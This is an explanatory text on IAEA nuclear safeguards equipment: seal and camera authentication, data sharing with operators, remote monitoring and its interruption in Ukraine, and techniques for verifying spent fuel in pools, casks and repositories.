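A public key doesn't need to be secret, but it must be protected against substitution. If an operator could replace a camera's public key in the Agency's records with his own, his forgeries would pass verification. The Agency therefore needs to record each device's public key while it has possession of the device, and to sign that record.

Other decisions limit the damage if a key leaks. If 100 seals share one key, an intruder who extracts it from one seal can forge records from all 100, so each seal should have its own. The Agency must also keep old public keys for as long as anyone might dispute an old image. Images that reached Vienna before a private key leaked are still good evidence, because the forger cannot change the Agency's copies. Images still stored at the plant are no longer reliable, since the forger could have replaced them and signed the replacements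 with any date. Sending images to Vienna frequently therefore reduces the harm from a leak.

A key that an attacker can predict is as bad as a leaked one. The analyser Richter describes would draw its random numbers from electrical noise in its own measurements. He expected this to defeat "all publicly known attacks" on its authentication. That claim is too strong, because good random numbers do not help if an intruder can read the finished key from memory.

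The Agency uses the term "security critical component" for a part whose secrets an intruder could exploit in this way. If someone has compromised such a part, the Agency cannot authenticate the equipment's data or use them to draw independent conclusions, even if every signature is valid.

The usual defence is to erase the keys when someone breaks in, as EOSS does. EOSS also monitors its temperature and erases the keys before the seal gets very cold, because some memory chips keep their contents for a long time without power at very low temperatures. An intruder could otherwise, in theory, freeze the seal, short-circuit its battery and read the keys. The batteries are in a separate outer compartment, so technicians can change them without exposing the keys.

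Erasure prevents forgery, but afterwards the seal cannot authenticate anything, and inspectors have to treat whatever it was attached to as unsealed until they can visit.

Sandia's prototype seal, which uses a physical unclonable function, stores no private key, according to Sandia Lab News. It regenerates the key when needed from the same tiny defects that identify the seal. If someone lifts or slides the seal, it produces a different key, and its responses no longer match the public key on record.

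### Validation, authorisation and ageing

Before inspectors may use a new device, the Agency validates and then authorises it. Validation establishes that the device works safely and securely as designed. If a manufacturer combines a validated camera with a validated seal, the Agency must also validate the combination, because the connection between them may introduce a new weakness. Authorisation establishes that the results are useful for verification, and it includes the vulnerability assessment. Richter recommends that assessors attack the whole system and not only its cryptography, because an intruder who finds a password on a technician's desk doesn't need to break a cipher.

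Custom safeguards equipment takes at least four to five years to design, test and approve, according to Richter. Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016), in *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, wrote that the Agency's cameras used technology from about 2007 and would need replacing from 2025. They expected the next system to run for at least ten years after installation. A designer's choice of cryptography may therefore have to withstand attackers 15 years later. EOSS seals, which entered use in 2006, relied on Triple DES. The US standards agency NIST stopped approving it for protecting new data at the end of 2023, 17 years later, and the Agency was still replacing EOSS seals in 2025.

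### Sharing instruments with Euratom and operators

In the European Union, Euratom and the IAEA inspect many of the same plants and can share joint-use equipment to avoid duplicating cameras. The IAEA authorises this equipment case by case, under a joint-use arrangement with procedures that keep the IAEA's conclusions independent. State and regional authorities supply some of the shared cameras and maintenance hardware, so the IAEA has to authenticate equipment that it did not buy and that others may also be able to open.

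Sharing an instrument with the operator requires more care. *Enhanced Data Authentication System* notes that safeguards normally depend on measurements fully independent of the operator's. But plants have many scales and barcode readers whose data would be useful to inspectors, so Sandia and two departments of the European Commission developed EDAS, a junction box that copies the data on an operator's cable, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to an inspector's computer.

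In *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues set out what the operator and the inspectors each required. The operator wanted a box that could not disturb the operator's signal, even if the box lost power. Inspectors could not be able to use it to send commands to the operator's instruments, and the operator had to be able to bypass it at any time. The inspectors wanted a complete, accurate, authentic and confidential copy of the data, with enough context to interpret it. The prototypes passed every test, including an attempt to send data from the box into the operator's line.

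The tests also exposed a conflict between the two lists. The clocks in the box and the instrument drift apart slightly, so the box could occasionally misread a bit. The standard computer codes for the letters P and Q differ by one bit, so a single error could turn one cylinder's barcode into another's. Some communication systems correct errors by having the receiver request the data again, but EDAS can't do this because the operator's first condition is that it must not interfere with the line. No such error occurred in several months of testing, but inspectors and operators would have to agree on how to handle one.

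*Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, describes a planned trial at the Westinghouse fuel plant at Springfields in England, where the team would copy the barcodes and weights of uranium hexafluoride cylinders as they entered and left. The operator and the team agreed to take the weight from the weighing terminal, not from the scale beneath the cylinder, so EDAS would sign whatever the terminal sent. If the operator had miscalibrated the terminal, inspectors would receive a wrong weight with a valid signature. This is a good reason to use EDAS as the paper suggests, to complement inspectors' own instruments and help explain anomalies.

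The operator also worried about what the data could reveal. If a cylinder enters at 14,800 kilograms and the same barcode leaves at 2,400, the plant has taken 12,400 kilograms of material from it. Over time, inspectors could estimate the plant's throughput and how long each cylinder stays, both of which the operator may regard as commercial secrets.

### Doctored equipment and spying

Measures that reassure one side about safeguards equipment often worry the other. Inspectors would like to bring their own sealed instruments and let nobody look inside, but the host then cannot rule out a hidden transmitter used for spying. If the host supplies the instruments, the inspectors cannot rule out that it has tampered with them.

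One remedy is to have a third party examine the design. An Australian team, for example, assessed the German-developed DCM-14 camera module for the Agency. Such a review can reassure both sides about the design, but it covers only particular units at a particular time, and someone could still alter the unit that goes into the plant.

Random selection deals with that risk. Suppose the host supplies ten identical detectors, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and four others to take apart at home. If the host has doctored two of the ten, he succeeds only if the inspectors use one of these and do not dismantle the other:

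2/10 × 5/9 ≈ 0.11

A host who doctors one detector has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and doctoring three or more lowers that chance. This assumes that the inspectors would recognise the alteration on examining a doctored detector. They may have to leave behind the detector they use, because the host will worry that its memory holds something secret, so they have to examine the others instead.

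Delayed release addresses the host's fear that live images could help a thief or saboteur. The camera system can hold each image for a set period before sending it, but it sends reports on the camera's condition at once so that the Agency can repair faults. A delay of one week uses up about a quarter of a one-month timeliness goal. According to Richter, operators may also worry that someone will alter the delay without telling them. That concern is greatest where the Agency can log in to its equipment remotely to update software. He expected states to allow such access only if the operator's security concerns were met.

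### Information barriers

The conflict is sharpest with nuclear warheads, since an ordinary measurement would reveal secret details of their design. An information barrier takes the full measurement but shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a green or red light. However, it also hides the data an inspector would use to check that the detector works, so a green light could mean either that the plutonium met the agreed criteria or that someone had wired the light to stay green. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to verify plutonium from weapons programmes.

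*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a method intended to keep warhead designs secret without relying on electronics or computer code. Neutrons pass through a warhead component known to be authentic and then through a metal filter made by the host, whose composition the inspectors do not know. Each isotope absorbs neutrons at particular energies, so the detector records a pattern that depends on the component and the filter together. The host then replaces the component with the one to be verified and leaves the filter in place. If the detector records the same pattern again, the two components match.

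In the experiment, a cylinder of 27 millimetres of molybdenum and 3 of tungsten stood in for the plutonium core of a warhead. The first filter added about 19 millimetres of molybdenum and 9 of tungsten. An inspector could at best work out the totals:

molybdenum: 27 + 19 = 46 mm

tungsten: 3 + 9 = 12 mm

The inspector could not tell how much of either metal was in the cylinder. The host has to supply a new filter each time the component is turned. Otherwise, the inspector could subtract one measurement from the other and learn something about the component's shape.

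The method took about five minutes of measurement to reject each cylinder with too much tungsten. A square block that matched the cylinder from the front passed at that angle, as Engel and Danagoulian had intended, but failed when they turned it by 45 and 90 degrees. An identical cylinder passed at all three angles.

They used no plutonium or uranium. The method would work only on a core that the host had already removed from its warhead, since the surrounding explosive could weaken the neutron beam about a thousandfold. The inspectors would still have to trust the detector's electronics to record the pattern correctly, but the host has less reason to stop them from examining those electronics because the filter hides the secret information.

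The comparison also depends on the reference component being authentic. Under the proposal, inspectors would pick a weapon at random during an unannounced visit to a missile base, on the assumption that a state would not deploy fakes. They would then accompany it to the measuring site under joint custody and seals. If they lost track of it on the way, a match would show only that two objects were alike, and both could be fakes.

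## Unattended monitoring and remote data transmission in place of inspectors

An unattended system takes measurements without an inspector present, and instruments that sign their own data can work this way for months. A remote system also sends its data out of the facility, to the IAEA in Vienna or one of its regional offices. In near-real-time monitoring, software analyses the data as events occur.

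An unattended camera can store its images on a disk that an inspector collects every three months. If the camera instead sends its images to Vienna every night, the monitoring is remote, but it is not near real time if nobody reviews them until the end of the quarter. An operator who removed a cask on the first day would then have three months before anyone looked at the images. Most remote monitoring leaves some delay of this kind. The Agency is developing near-real-time systems for two facilities in Japan and for the Finnish spent fuel repository.

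### Counting fuel at a CANDU reactor

CANDU operators refuel the reactor almost daily while it runs, and inspectors cannot reach the fuel until it arrives in the storage pool. *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2024) explains that designers therefore began building monitors into the standard plant in the late 1970s. The monitors follow each bundle of used fuel in three stages.

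The first instrument is the core discharge monitor. Its detectors sit in the reactor vault, the shielded room around the core, and register the neutrons and gamma rays that a used fuel bundle gives off as the fuelling machine removes it. A camera there would show that the machine had moved, but not whether it had removed fuel.

The bundle counter comes next, at the port through which fuel enters the pool. *Performance of a Prototype Spent Fuel Bundle Counter* (Allen and Stirling, 1979) describes a version with four Geiger counters and a microprocessor that interprets their signals. Bundle counters also register bundles that go back from the pool towards the reactor. Otherwise, an operator could send the same bundle through twice to make up for one that had gone elsewhere. According to Richter, the first bundle counter entered service at a CANDU reactor in 1975 and ran for years without failure.

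Cameras then watch the pool. At some stations, seals on fuel containers supplement the cameras, and others have radiation instruments as a back-up. Bernstein and colleagues add that the Agency monitors other openings in the vault where necessary, to confirm that all the used fuel passes the counter.

Suppose the operator declares that eight bundles left the core on Tuesday. The inspector can compare the three sets of data with the declaration:

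| Core discharge monitor | Bundle counter | Pool cameras | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 leave the core | 8 enter the pool | nothing leaves | all eight bundles are in the pool |
| 8 leave the core | 6 enter the pool | nothing leaves | two are still in the fuelling machine, the counter missed them, or they left another way |
| 6 leave the core | 8 enter the pool | nothing leaves | the monitor missed two, or two were already in the machine |
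| 8 leave the core | 8 enter the pool | an undeclared container leaves | someone may have removed fuel from the pool |

If everything agrees, the inspector can account for each bundle from core to pool, even though nobody from the Agency saw it move. The instruments do not measure how much plutonium each bundle contains.

The count does not have to be perfect. A used CANDU bundle contains roughly 70 grams of plutonium, so a significant quantity takes about 115 bundles. A reactor that discharges 12 bundles a day produces 1,080 in three months, the timeliness goal for spent fuel. If the counter missed 1 per cent of them, the error would be about 11 bundles, a tenth of a significant quantity. Left uncorrected, these errors would add up to more than a significant quantity in less than three years, so inspectors still need to check the pool periodically.

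Research reactors present a different problem, because an operator can place uranium targets near the core and make plutonium in them without the Agency's knowledge. At some reactors above 25 megawatts of heat, the Agency therefore monitors power, either by measuring neutrons or by measuring the flow of coolant and how much it warms up. If 500 kilograms of water pass through the core each second and warm by 12 °C, the power is

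500 × 4.18 × 12 ≈ 25,000 kilowatts, or 25 megawatts

As a rule of thumb, a reactor can make about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. A reactor running at 25 megawatts for 300 days could therefore make about 7.5 kilograms, nearly a significant quantity. The Agency does not use such monitors at light-water power reactors. Bernstein and colleagues report that the monitors proved intrusive and hard to maintain there, and offered little benefit compared with seals and cameras.

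### From telephone lines to routine use

RECOVER (Remote Continual Verification), begun by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was the first large effort to send safeguards data to Vienna. It used commercial telephone lines to report whether cameras and containment devices were working, and tests around the world showed that this was feasible. Images would have been much harder to send. At 1,200 bits a second, a plausible speed for a telephone link of the time, a 50-kilobyte image would take more than five minutes, while a short status message would take less than a second.

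The main doubt was whether the system would be useful. According to GAO's *RECOVER* (1983), a report by the US Congress's auditors, an initial study had found it potentially cost-effective at only a small percentage of installations. The IAEA thought that it might make safeguards more credible but would not reduce routine inspections. The project was two to three years behind schedule, and nobody had examined the legal and political obstacles. The auditors recommended ending its development for the IAEA if the Agency would not commit to accepting a system that met the Agency's criteria. According to GAO, the US government later phased out RECOVER in favour of a broader project on remote verification, with the IAEA closely involved.

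Other countries continued the work. Richter describes further development in Japan, a German system called LOVER for use within a single local area, and an Australian system that could send video over telephone networks. The IAEA had not expected RECOVER to replace inspections, but in 1992 the European working group on containment and surveillance proposed that unattended and remote monitoring replace some of them, with staff in Vienna evaluating the data. The group expected lower costs, less disruption for operators and lower radiation doses for everyone involved.

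The IAEA now approves remote transmission plant by plant. In the year to June 2024, its approvals covered routine use at light-water reactors and a store in Switzerland, and at stores in Mexico and Slovenia where transmission is used with dual C/S. The following year, the IAEA approved routine transmission from light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

Bernstein and colleagues describe the practice at light-water reactors in 2009, when inspectors verified the whole inventory once a year and came every three months to check that the seals and cameras at the spent fuel pool were intact and working. If staff in Vienna can read the electronic seals and review the images, the visits between yearly inventories lose much of their purpose. Inspectors are still needed for the yearly inventory and to check any metal cap seals, which cannot send data.

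### Early warning of faults

State-of-health data can be as useful as the images. A camera may report its battery voltage, temperature and free storage each day, along with the time of its last image. These data let technicians find a fault before months of evidence are lost, though they contain no information about the nuclear material.

If inspectors visit every 90 days and a camera without remote reporting fails on day 10, they discover the failure on day 90, after 80 days with no images. With remote reporting, if IAEA staff in Vienna notice a missing report on day 11 and a technician repairs the camera a week later, the gap is eight days. A report of falling battery voltage might have allowed the technician to come before the camera failed, leaving no gap. According to the IAEA, the two main benefits of remote transmission are that declining performance is detected early and that inspectors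 no longer have to collect data at the site.

A report can also go missing because the connection has failed while the camera is still working. No images are lost as long as the camera has room to store them, but staff in Vienna may be unable to tell whether the camera or the connection has failed, so someone at the plant has to check.

### Inspection days, costs and availability

It is harder to establish how many inspection days remote monitoring saves. *Operational Transparency* (Whitlock and Trask, 2011) reports that CANDU reactors cost the IAEA more to safeguard than other designs, because fuel moves daily and frequently goes to dry storage. It credits remote monitoring and less frequent inspections with significant savings, but gives no number of days. Canada and the IAEA are now adding more cameras and unattended monitors at CANDU sites. In 2024 the IAEA said only that this "may" reduce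 the presence of inspectors.

Worldwide figures do not show whether remote monitoring reduces inspectors' field work. An IAEA brochure hosted online by the American Nuclear Society lists 1,314 facilities and other locations under safeguards in 2018, which works out at an average of 10.4 field days each. In 2023 the average was 10.5, although the number of remotely monitored facilities had risen from 137 to 165. If each of the 28 additional facilities had saved ten field days a year, the total saving would have been 280 days, or 2 per cent of the Agency's field work. A change in the number or type of inspections elsewhere could easily hide a saving of that size.

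Whether remote transmission saves money depends on how often inspectors would otherwise visit. Suppose a visit takes two inspectors three days, at €1,500 per inspector per day including travel, and remote transmission costs €40,000 a year in equipment, line charges and maintenance. Replacing three visits a year saves €27,000, less than the system costs. At a plant inspected monthly, replacing nine of the twelve visits saves €81,000, about twice the cost. These amounts are invented, but they show how a system like RECOVER could work technically and still pay for itself at only a few sites. Richter adds that the number of facilities in a country, the quality of its communications and the cost of archiving also affect the result.

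Whitlock explains that wall brackets, conduits and cabinets for monitoring equipment cost little when designers plan for them in a new plant, but a lot to add to a finished one. The equipment also wears out, and the Agency expects that from the late 2020s, replacing its present equipment, computers and laboratory instruments will cost more than governments have contributed in the past. Part of any saving on inspectors will therefore have to be spent on new equipment.

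The best published evidence of reliability is the Agency's figure of more than 99.9 per cent availability. In ordinary engineering use, that would mean less than nine hours of downtime a year, but the Agency counts failures per use instead of hours:

availability = 1 − (system failures ÷ total system uses)

The formula gives 99.92 per cent availability for four failures in 5,000 uses, whether each failure lasted an hour or two months. High availability is necessary for detecting cheating, but the formula does not measure the chance of detection. A camera that records a photograph placed in front of its lens has not failed, and neither has a bundle counter that an operator has bypassed.

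### Ukraine since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested remote monitoring under conditions few designers had planned for. Russian forces occupied the Chornobyl site, which holds spent fuel from its closed reactors. On 9 March, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said the Agency had lost its connection to the monitoring systems there. The Agency was still receiving no data from them in April, according to the IAEA's *Update 57*, and Grossi was planning a mission to repair the systems.

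The Russian forces had left by the time the mission arrived on 26 April. Technicians upgraded the unattended systems and IAEA staff set up new satellite channels. In early May, the Agency announced that it had recovered all the data from the site's unattended systems, according to *IAEA says remote transfer of Chernobyl NPP monitoring data restored* (2022), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Lokmat Times' *IAEA says restored remote transfer of safeguards data from Chornobyl NPP* reported that one facility there still needed work before it could transmit. After that work was finished, IAEA's *Update 75* (2022) announced that data were arriving in full from every Ukrainian site with remote systems, for the first time since the two-month interruption.

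The recovered data filled the gap in the record, but for two months nobody in Vienna could have learned from these systems that fuel was missing. This delay was shorter than the three-month timeliness goal for spent fuel, though the Agency would also have needed time to review the data. The same interruption would have exceeded the one-month goal for separated plutonium, even if every image had survived.

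At the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces had also occupied, the Agency sent its data over Vodafone's mobile network, and the connection failed on 30 May. Bellona (2022), a news report by a Norwegian environmental organisation, attributes the failure to Russian troop activity. The Ukrainian operator, Energoatom, said that it and Vodafone had restored the connection on 10 June, while the IAEA gives 12 June. Energoatom also said that protected servers at the plant had kept all the data and sent them to the IAEA after reconnection, according to Interfax's *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption* (2022).

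The connection failed again from 25 June to 1 July. Energoatom blamed the occupiers for cutting off all Ukrainian mobile operators in Enerhodar, the town beside the plant (*The connection between Zaporizhia NPP and IAEA is restored*, 2022). By the IAEA's dates, the connection was down for about 19 of the 32 days from 30 May to 1 July. A second Ukrainian mobile operator would not have helped, because the same action cut off all of them. Satellite channels like those at Chornobyl avoid this weakness, although an occupying force can still remove an antenna or cut its power.

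An occupying force has access to evidence stored at the plant. Signatures and running numbers would expose altered or missing records if the instruments added them before sending the data to the servers. But even an intact record shows only what the instruments covered. As of July 2022, the IAEA had not visited Zaporizhzhia since before the war. Grossi had argued in May that safeguards also required verification in the field, and called the situation "unsustainable". He led a team to the plant that September.

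The Agency continued to send people to Ukraine, at some risk. In the year to June 2024, it supplied its missions there with armoured vests, helmets, sleeping bags, food, water and special medical kits. It also relies on unattended monitoring with remote transmission at a new central store for spent fuel on the Chornobyl site. Its reports conflict about the transfers of fuel to this store from three other power stations. According to the 2024 report, the transfers "continued for the second year", but according to the 2025 report, they had stopped in 2022 because of the war and had since resumed.

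In mid-2025 the Agency expected that in 2026 it would finish installing the infrastructure for its equipment at the shelter over Chornobyl's damaged reactor 4. The European Union noted in 2025 that inspectors still could not reach some of Ukraine's declared material.

### Whether sensors can replace people

Sensors can monitor the vault of a running CANDU reactor, which people could not do. Elsewhere, they can replace visits to collect data or check that equipment is working. They are a poor substitute for visits to find out whether the plant has changed.

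An inspector may notice a new doorway, fresh paint on a cask or a machine that does not appear in the plans, and can then take measurements or question the staff. A sensor records only the signals it was designed to detect, at the place where it was installed. If an operator made a new exit from a reactor vault, the bundle counter would still work correctly but would miss any bundles removed through that exit. The Agency therefore checks on site that a plant matches its design information, as well as checking its instruments.

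To reduce this weakness, Whitlock and Trask propose using software to continuously analyse hundreds of signals from a CANDU plant, including neutron levels, temperatures and the positions of the fuelling machines, and condense them into fewer than ten indicators of normal operation. They explain that the Agency currently consults a plant's operating data only to investigate anomalies. The software could also predict from the state of the core which fuel the operator was likely to replace, and compare this with the actual movements. Inspectors would not have to foresee every method of misuse, because many methods would disturb the normal pattern.

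However, the signals come from the operator's own instruments. Whitlock and Trask argue that the relationships among hundreds of signals would be hard to imitate. That is reasonable protection against someone who alters a few readings by hand, but less so against a state with a good computer model of its own reactor. They acknowledge that the signals need authentication and suggest signing each one at its source. Even then, the system could not detect a change that affected none of the signals.

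The Agency also needs inspectors to resolve anomalies. Workers can accidentally block a camera, damage a seal or place shielding in front of a detector, and Whitlock notes that the Agency has to follow up such events. Faster analysis helps only if inspectors can respond quickly. If software raises an alarm within a minute but inspectors need two weeks to obtain access, the Agency may not know until then whether anyone took material, and two weeks could be long enough to turn plutonium oxide into weapon parts. Remote monitoring therefore works best with short-notice visits. Whitlock and Trask describe this combination in countries including Canada, where inspections are less frequent but come at random times.

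States may object to sending any data abroad because they fear sabotage or the loss of commercial secrets. The Agency can encrypt and delay images, and can send only those that coincide with a radiation signal. A state might also agree to transmit state-of-health data while the images stay at the plant. The Agency would then know that the cameras were working but not what they had recorded, much as with RECOVER. The state would also keep physical control of the evidence, and Iran later used such control to withhold recordings.

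The host state also controls the electricity and usually the communications network. Batteries, local storage and a satellite channel reduce this dependence, and a state that cuts the connection draws attention to itself. But IAEA staff in Vienna can't distinguish a deliberate cut from an innocent failure by the loss of signal alone. At a plant that has already had two outages in a month, a third would not be strong evidence of cheating, and an operator could use it to hide cheating. The stored record may show what happened during the outage. If the storage unit is missing or its seal is broken, inspectors have to go to the plant and measure the material again.

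## Spent fuel in pools, dry casks and geological repositories

As spent fuel moves from a pool to a dry cask to a geological repository, it becomes harder to measure, and inspectors have to rely more on continuity of knowledge. In a pool, an inspector can see an assembly through the water. In a dry cask, the assembly is behind thick steel or concrete, and in a repository it will be under more than 400 metres of rock.

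A typical fuel assembly from a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, is about four metres long and has 264 fuel rods, or pins, in a square bundle. When it leaves the reactor, it contains roughly 4.5 kilograms of plutonium, or 17 grams per rod. It will spend years in a pool, and in many countries decades in a dry cask, before it goes underground. No assembly has yet reached that last stage, because no repository for spent fuel is operating. Finland and Sweden plan to skip dry-cask storage and move fuel from pools to an encapsulation plant, where workers will seal it in copper canisters for burial.

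### In the pool

The water in a pool cools the fuel and shields people from its radiation. Inspectors can stand on a bridge above the racks, count the assemblies, compare their positions with the operator's map and read some of the serial numbers. Between visits, cameras watch for casks or other containers large enough to carry fuel away.

Counting assemblies would not reveal a steel dummy with the right shape and identification number, so inspectors look for the Cherenkov light that spent fuel produces in water. Light travels through water at about three quarters of its speed in a vacuum. Gamma rays from the fuel knock electrons out of atoms in the water, and some of these electrons move faster than light does there, which produces a faint, mostly ultraviolet glow. Inspectors view the glow through an instrument that filters out light from the lamps in the hall. From directly above a spent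 assembly, they see bright water between the dark ends of the rods.

A steel dummy produces no glow of its own, but gamma rays from neighbouring assemblies can light the water around it, so inspectors have to judge the pattern of the light as well as its brightness. Old fuel that was used little in the reactor glows only dimly. Fuel in closed cans, such as North Korea's rods from the 1990s, may show no useful pattern.

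Viewing is also slow. If a pool holds 1,500 assemblies and each takes a minute, one pass takes 25 hours. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised the Robotized Cherenkov Viewing Device, a partly autonomous machine that takes readings from the water's surface. It improves accuracy and reduces the time staff spend near the pool, which lowers their radiation dose. It also works in covered pools, where inspectors have no clear view from a bridge. Swedish and Finnish support programmes helped test it, and an Australian one supplied computer-vision software.

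The Agency authorised the robot for detecting partial defects, which are assemblies with some of their rods removed. Partial defects are much harder to detect than missing assemblies. At 17 grams of plutonium per rod, about 470 rods contain one significant quantity. An operator could obtain them by taking two whole assemblies, which would leave two empty positions or two dummies. The operator could also take 26 rods from each of 18 assemblies and replace them with steel rods. Every assembly would then still be in place, with the right serial number and nine tenths of its fuel.

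The usual partial-defect test for spent fuel aims to detect the replacement of about half the rods, so it could miss the second scheme. The fork detector, another common instrument, counts neutrons and gamma rays on two sides of an assembly, but it can detect only a gross deviation, according to *Fuel rod classification from Passive Gamma Emission Tomography (PGET)* (2020). Cameras make the scheme riskier, because workers would need special tools and many hours to take apart 18 assemblies, and would then have to get the rods out of the hall. But operators sometimes dismantle assemblies to replace leaking rods, so the work might not look suspicious.

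While the fuel stays in the pool, inspectors can recover from most failures. If a camera stops for a week, they can recount the assemblies and check their Cherenkov glow.

### From the pool to a dry cask

Loading a cask is the last easy opportunity to measure the spent fuel assemblies. Workers lower the open cask into the pool. An inspector or an unattended instrument identifies each assembly and tests it for missing rods before a machine places it in the cask. Workers then put on the lid under water, lift the cask out, drain it, dry the inside and bolt or weld it shut.

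Inspectors usually cannot attach the final seals until the lid is secure, and draining and drying the cask can take days. A camera has to cover the cask from the last measurement until the seals are on, including on its route out of the pool hall. A gap in that record would matter more than a gap of the same length a month earlier, because inspectors would then be sealing a cask whose contents might have changed since the last measurement.

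A cask with 24 assemblies like this one contains about 108 kilograms of plutonium, or 13.5 significant quantities. To measure the fuel again, the operator would have to return the cask to a pool or a shielded cell and open it. A dry store may have neither, especially after the power station beside it has closed. This is why dry stores use dual C/S. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved such a system for a dry store in Brazil.

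Two seals on the lid do not protect the base, and lifting a 100-tonne cask to check its base at every inspection would be expensive and somewhat dangerous. Inspectors can instead seal the cask to an anchor in the floor, using a cable so short that tilting or lifting the cask would break it. Alternatively, they can seal the only crane strong enough to lift the cask. If the seals are intact and nobody could have reached the base through the floor, inspectors do not need to examine it. Laser systems can also detect whether a cask has moved or its surface has changed.

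Dry storage was meant to be temporary, but many countries have nowhere to send the fuel. The United States has about 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel and no permanent site for it, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026). Evidence of what a cask contains may therefore have to last much longer than the seals on the cask.

### Measuring through the wall of a cask

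Radiation detectors outside a cask mostly register radiation from the assemblies nearest the wall. Caesium-137 is the main source of gamma rays in old fuel, and fewer than one in a thousand of its gamma rays could cross a neighbouring assembly without being absorbed or deflected. Those few would still have to pass through the wall. Neutrons penetrate steel and uranium better, but they scatter so often that their origin is hard to determine from a detector's readings, and casks have layers designed to absorb them.

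Inspectors can still use neutrons as a fingerprint. They measure the neutron count at many points around the cask soon after loading, and on a later visit they check whether the pattern is the same. The pattern should fade at a known rate. Most of the neutrons in fuel of this kind come from curium-244, which has a half-life of about 18 years, so after ten years the count should be

0.5^(10/18) ≈ 68 per cent

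of its original value. A much lower count would suggest that someone had removed fuel. But if an assembly at the centre contributes 2 per cent of the count and repeat measurements vary by 3 per cent, its removal would go unnoticed. Like a seal, a fingerprint also cannot show what was in the cask to begin with.

Muons can reach the centre. They resemble heavy electrons, arise when cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere, and are energetic enough to pass right through a cask. Dense material deflects them slightly. With one detector on each side of the cask, physicists can compare each muon's direction before and after. The typical angle grows with the square root of the amount of material in its path, which physicists count in radiation lengths. Two steel walls, each 25 centimetres thick, come to about 28 radiation lengths, and an assembly adds about ten. For a muon that crosses a row of assemblies,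 the relative angles are

four assemblies: √(28 + 40) ≈ 8.2

three assemblies: √(28 + 30) ≈ 7.6

One missing assembly therefore reduces the typical angle by about 8 per cent. If every muon had the same known energy, roughly 800 would be enough to detect the difference with good confidence. But their energies vary, and few muons travel at the shallow angles needed to cross a cask from side to side, so a measurement can take days or weeks.

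Physicists from Los Alamos National Laboratory tested muon scattering on a Westinghouse cask in Idaho that held 18 assemblies in 24 positions. Their results, published in 2018, showed that the method could reveal missing assemblies without anyone opening the cask. The conditions were favourable, since a quarter of the positions were empty and the physicists knew the loading pattern. An operator who expected a muon scan could fill empty positions with lead or depleted uranium, which deflect muons much as fuel does. Such dummies emit hardly any neutrons, so combining muon scans with a neutron fingerprint would work better than using either alone, although both might miss a dummy at the centre.

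Antineutrinos come only from radioactive decay and pass through a cask almost unhindered, so a lead dummy would not produce the right signal. They are hard to detect, however, because almost all of them also pass through the detector. The usual detection reaction needs an antineutrino of at least 1.8 million electronvolts. Most antineutrinos from spent fuel have less energy than that, and the most energetic reach only about 3 million (Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues, 2020, *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security*). Reactor experiments have probably registered some from spent fuel, but could not separate them from the reactor's own.

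Suppose a detector beside a cask of 24 assemblies records 1,000 antineutrinos a year. Removing one assembly would lower the annual count by about 42. Random variation in that count is about √1,000, or 32, so a year's count would be weak evidence of the removal even with no background signals. Removing half the fuel would be obvious within weeks.

In *Nu Tools*, Akindele, Bowden and colleagues (2021) asked 41 experts in nuclear energy and security where antineutrino detectors might be useful. They concluded that the detectors could potentially meet a real need to measure the contents of dry casks, but are unlikely to be suitable for repositories. None of these methods can yet detect through a cask wall that a few rods are missing, so inspectors still depend on the test they made before the lid went on.

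### The last measurement before burial

According to World Nuclear News' *Finland notifies fuel suppliers of final disposal plans*, the Finnish Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) told the countries that supplied Finland's uranium that nobody can verify spent fuel once it is in a repository, so all checks must be done before then. In practice the cut-off comes earlier, at encapsulation, when workers weld the fuel into a canister with an iron insert and a copper shell. Finch and colleagues describe the resulting reliance on containment and surveillance as "unprecedented".

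The plutonium in spent fuel will remain a concern long after burial. In 300 years, the caesium-137 that makes the fuel so dangerous to handle will have fallen to about a thousandth of its present amount, but more than 99 per cent of the plutonium-239 will still be there. A future government could therefore find the fuel easier to reprocess than it is today. If inspectors had accepted an assembly in which steel rods had replaced 26 of the fuel rods, nobody would have a practical way to discover the mistake after burial.

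Finland therefore plans to check individual rods using passive gamma emission tomography, which the IAEA approved for spent fuel at the end of 2017. Operators lower the fuel assembly through the middle of a ring-shaped instrument under water. Inside the ring, two banks of small gamma detectors rotate around the fuel behind narrow slits. Each detector registers the total radiation from the rods in line with its slit, and software combines the readings into a picture of the assembly's cross-section.

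A square of four rods shows how this works. If each intact rod gives a reading of 1 and the bottom right rod is missing, the two rows give 2 and 1, and so do the two columns. Only one arrangement fits these readings. If two rods at opposite corners are missing, however, every row and column gives 1, and the remaining rods could lie on either diagonal. A third view, along a diagonal, shows which one. An assembly with hundreds of rods needs views from hundreds of angles.

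The centre is hard to image here too. Outer rods absorb much of the radiation from inner ones, so a dark spot in the middle may be a missing rod or only a shadow. The software has to estimate the absorption and the radiation together. *Quantitative Imaging and Automated Fuel Pin Identification for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2020) covers automatic rod recognition, and *Robust Model-Based Iteration for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2026) continues work on image reconstruction.

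Tomography shows which rods are radioactive, but not how much fissile material they contain. Finland will therefore combine it with a neutron method called passive neutron albedo reactivity. An instrument counts the assembly's neutrons twice, once with surroundings that reflect slow neutrons back into the fuel and once with a cadmium layer that absorbs them. Reflected neutrons cause extra fissions if fissile material is present, so the ratio of the two counts rises with the fissile content.

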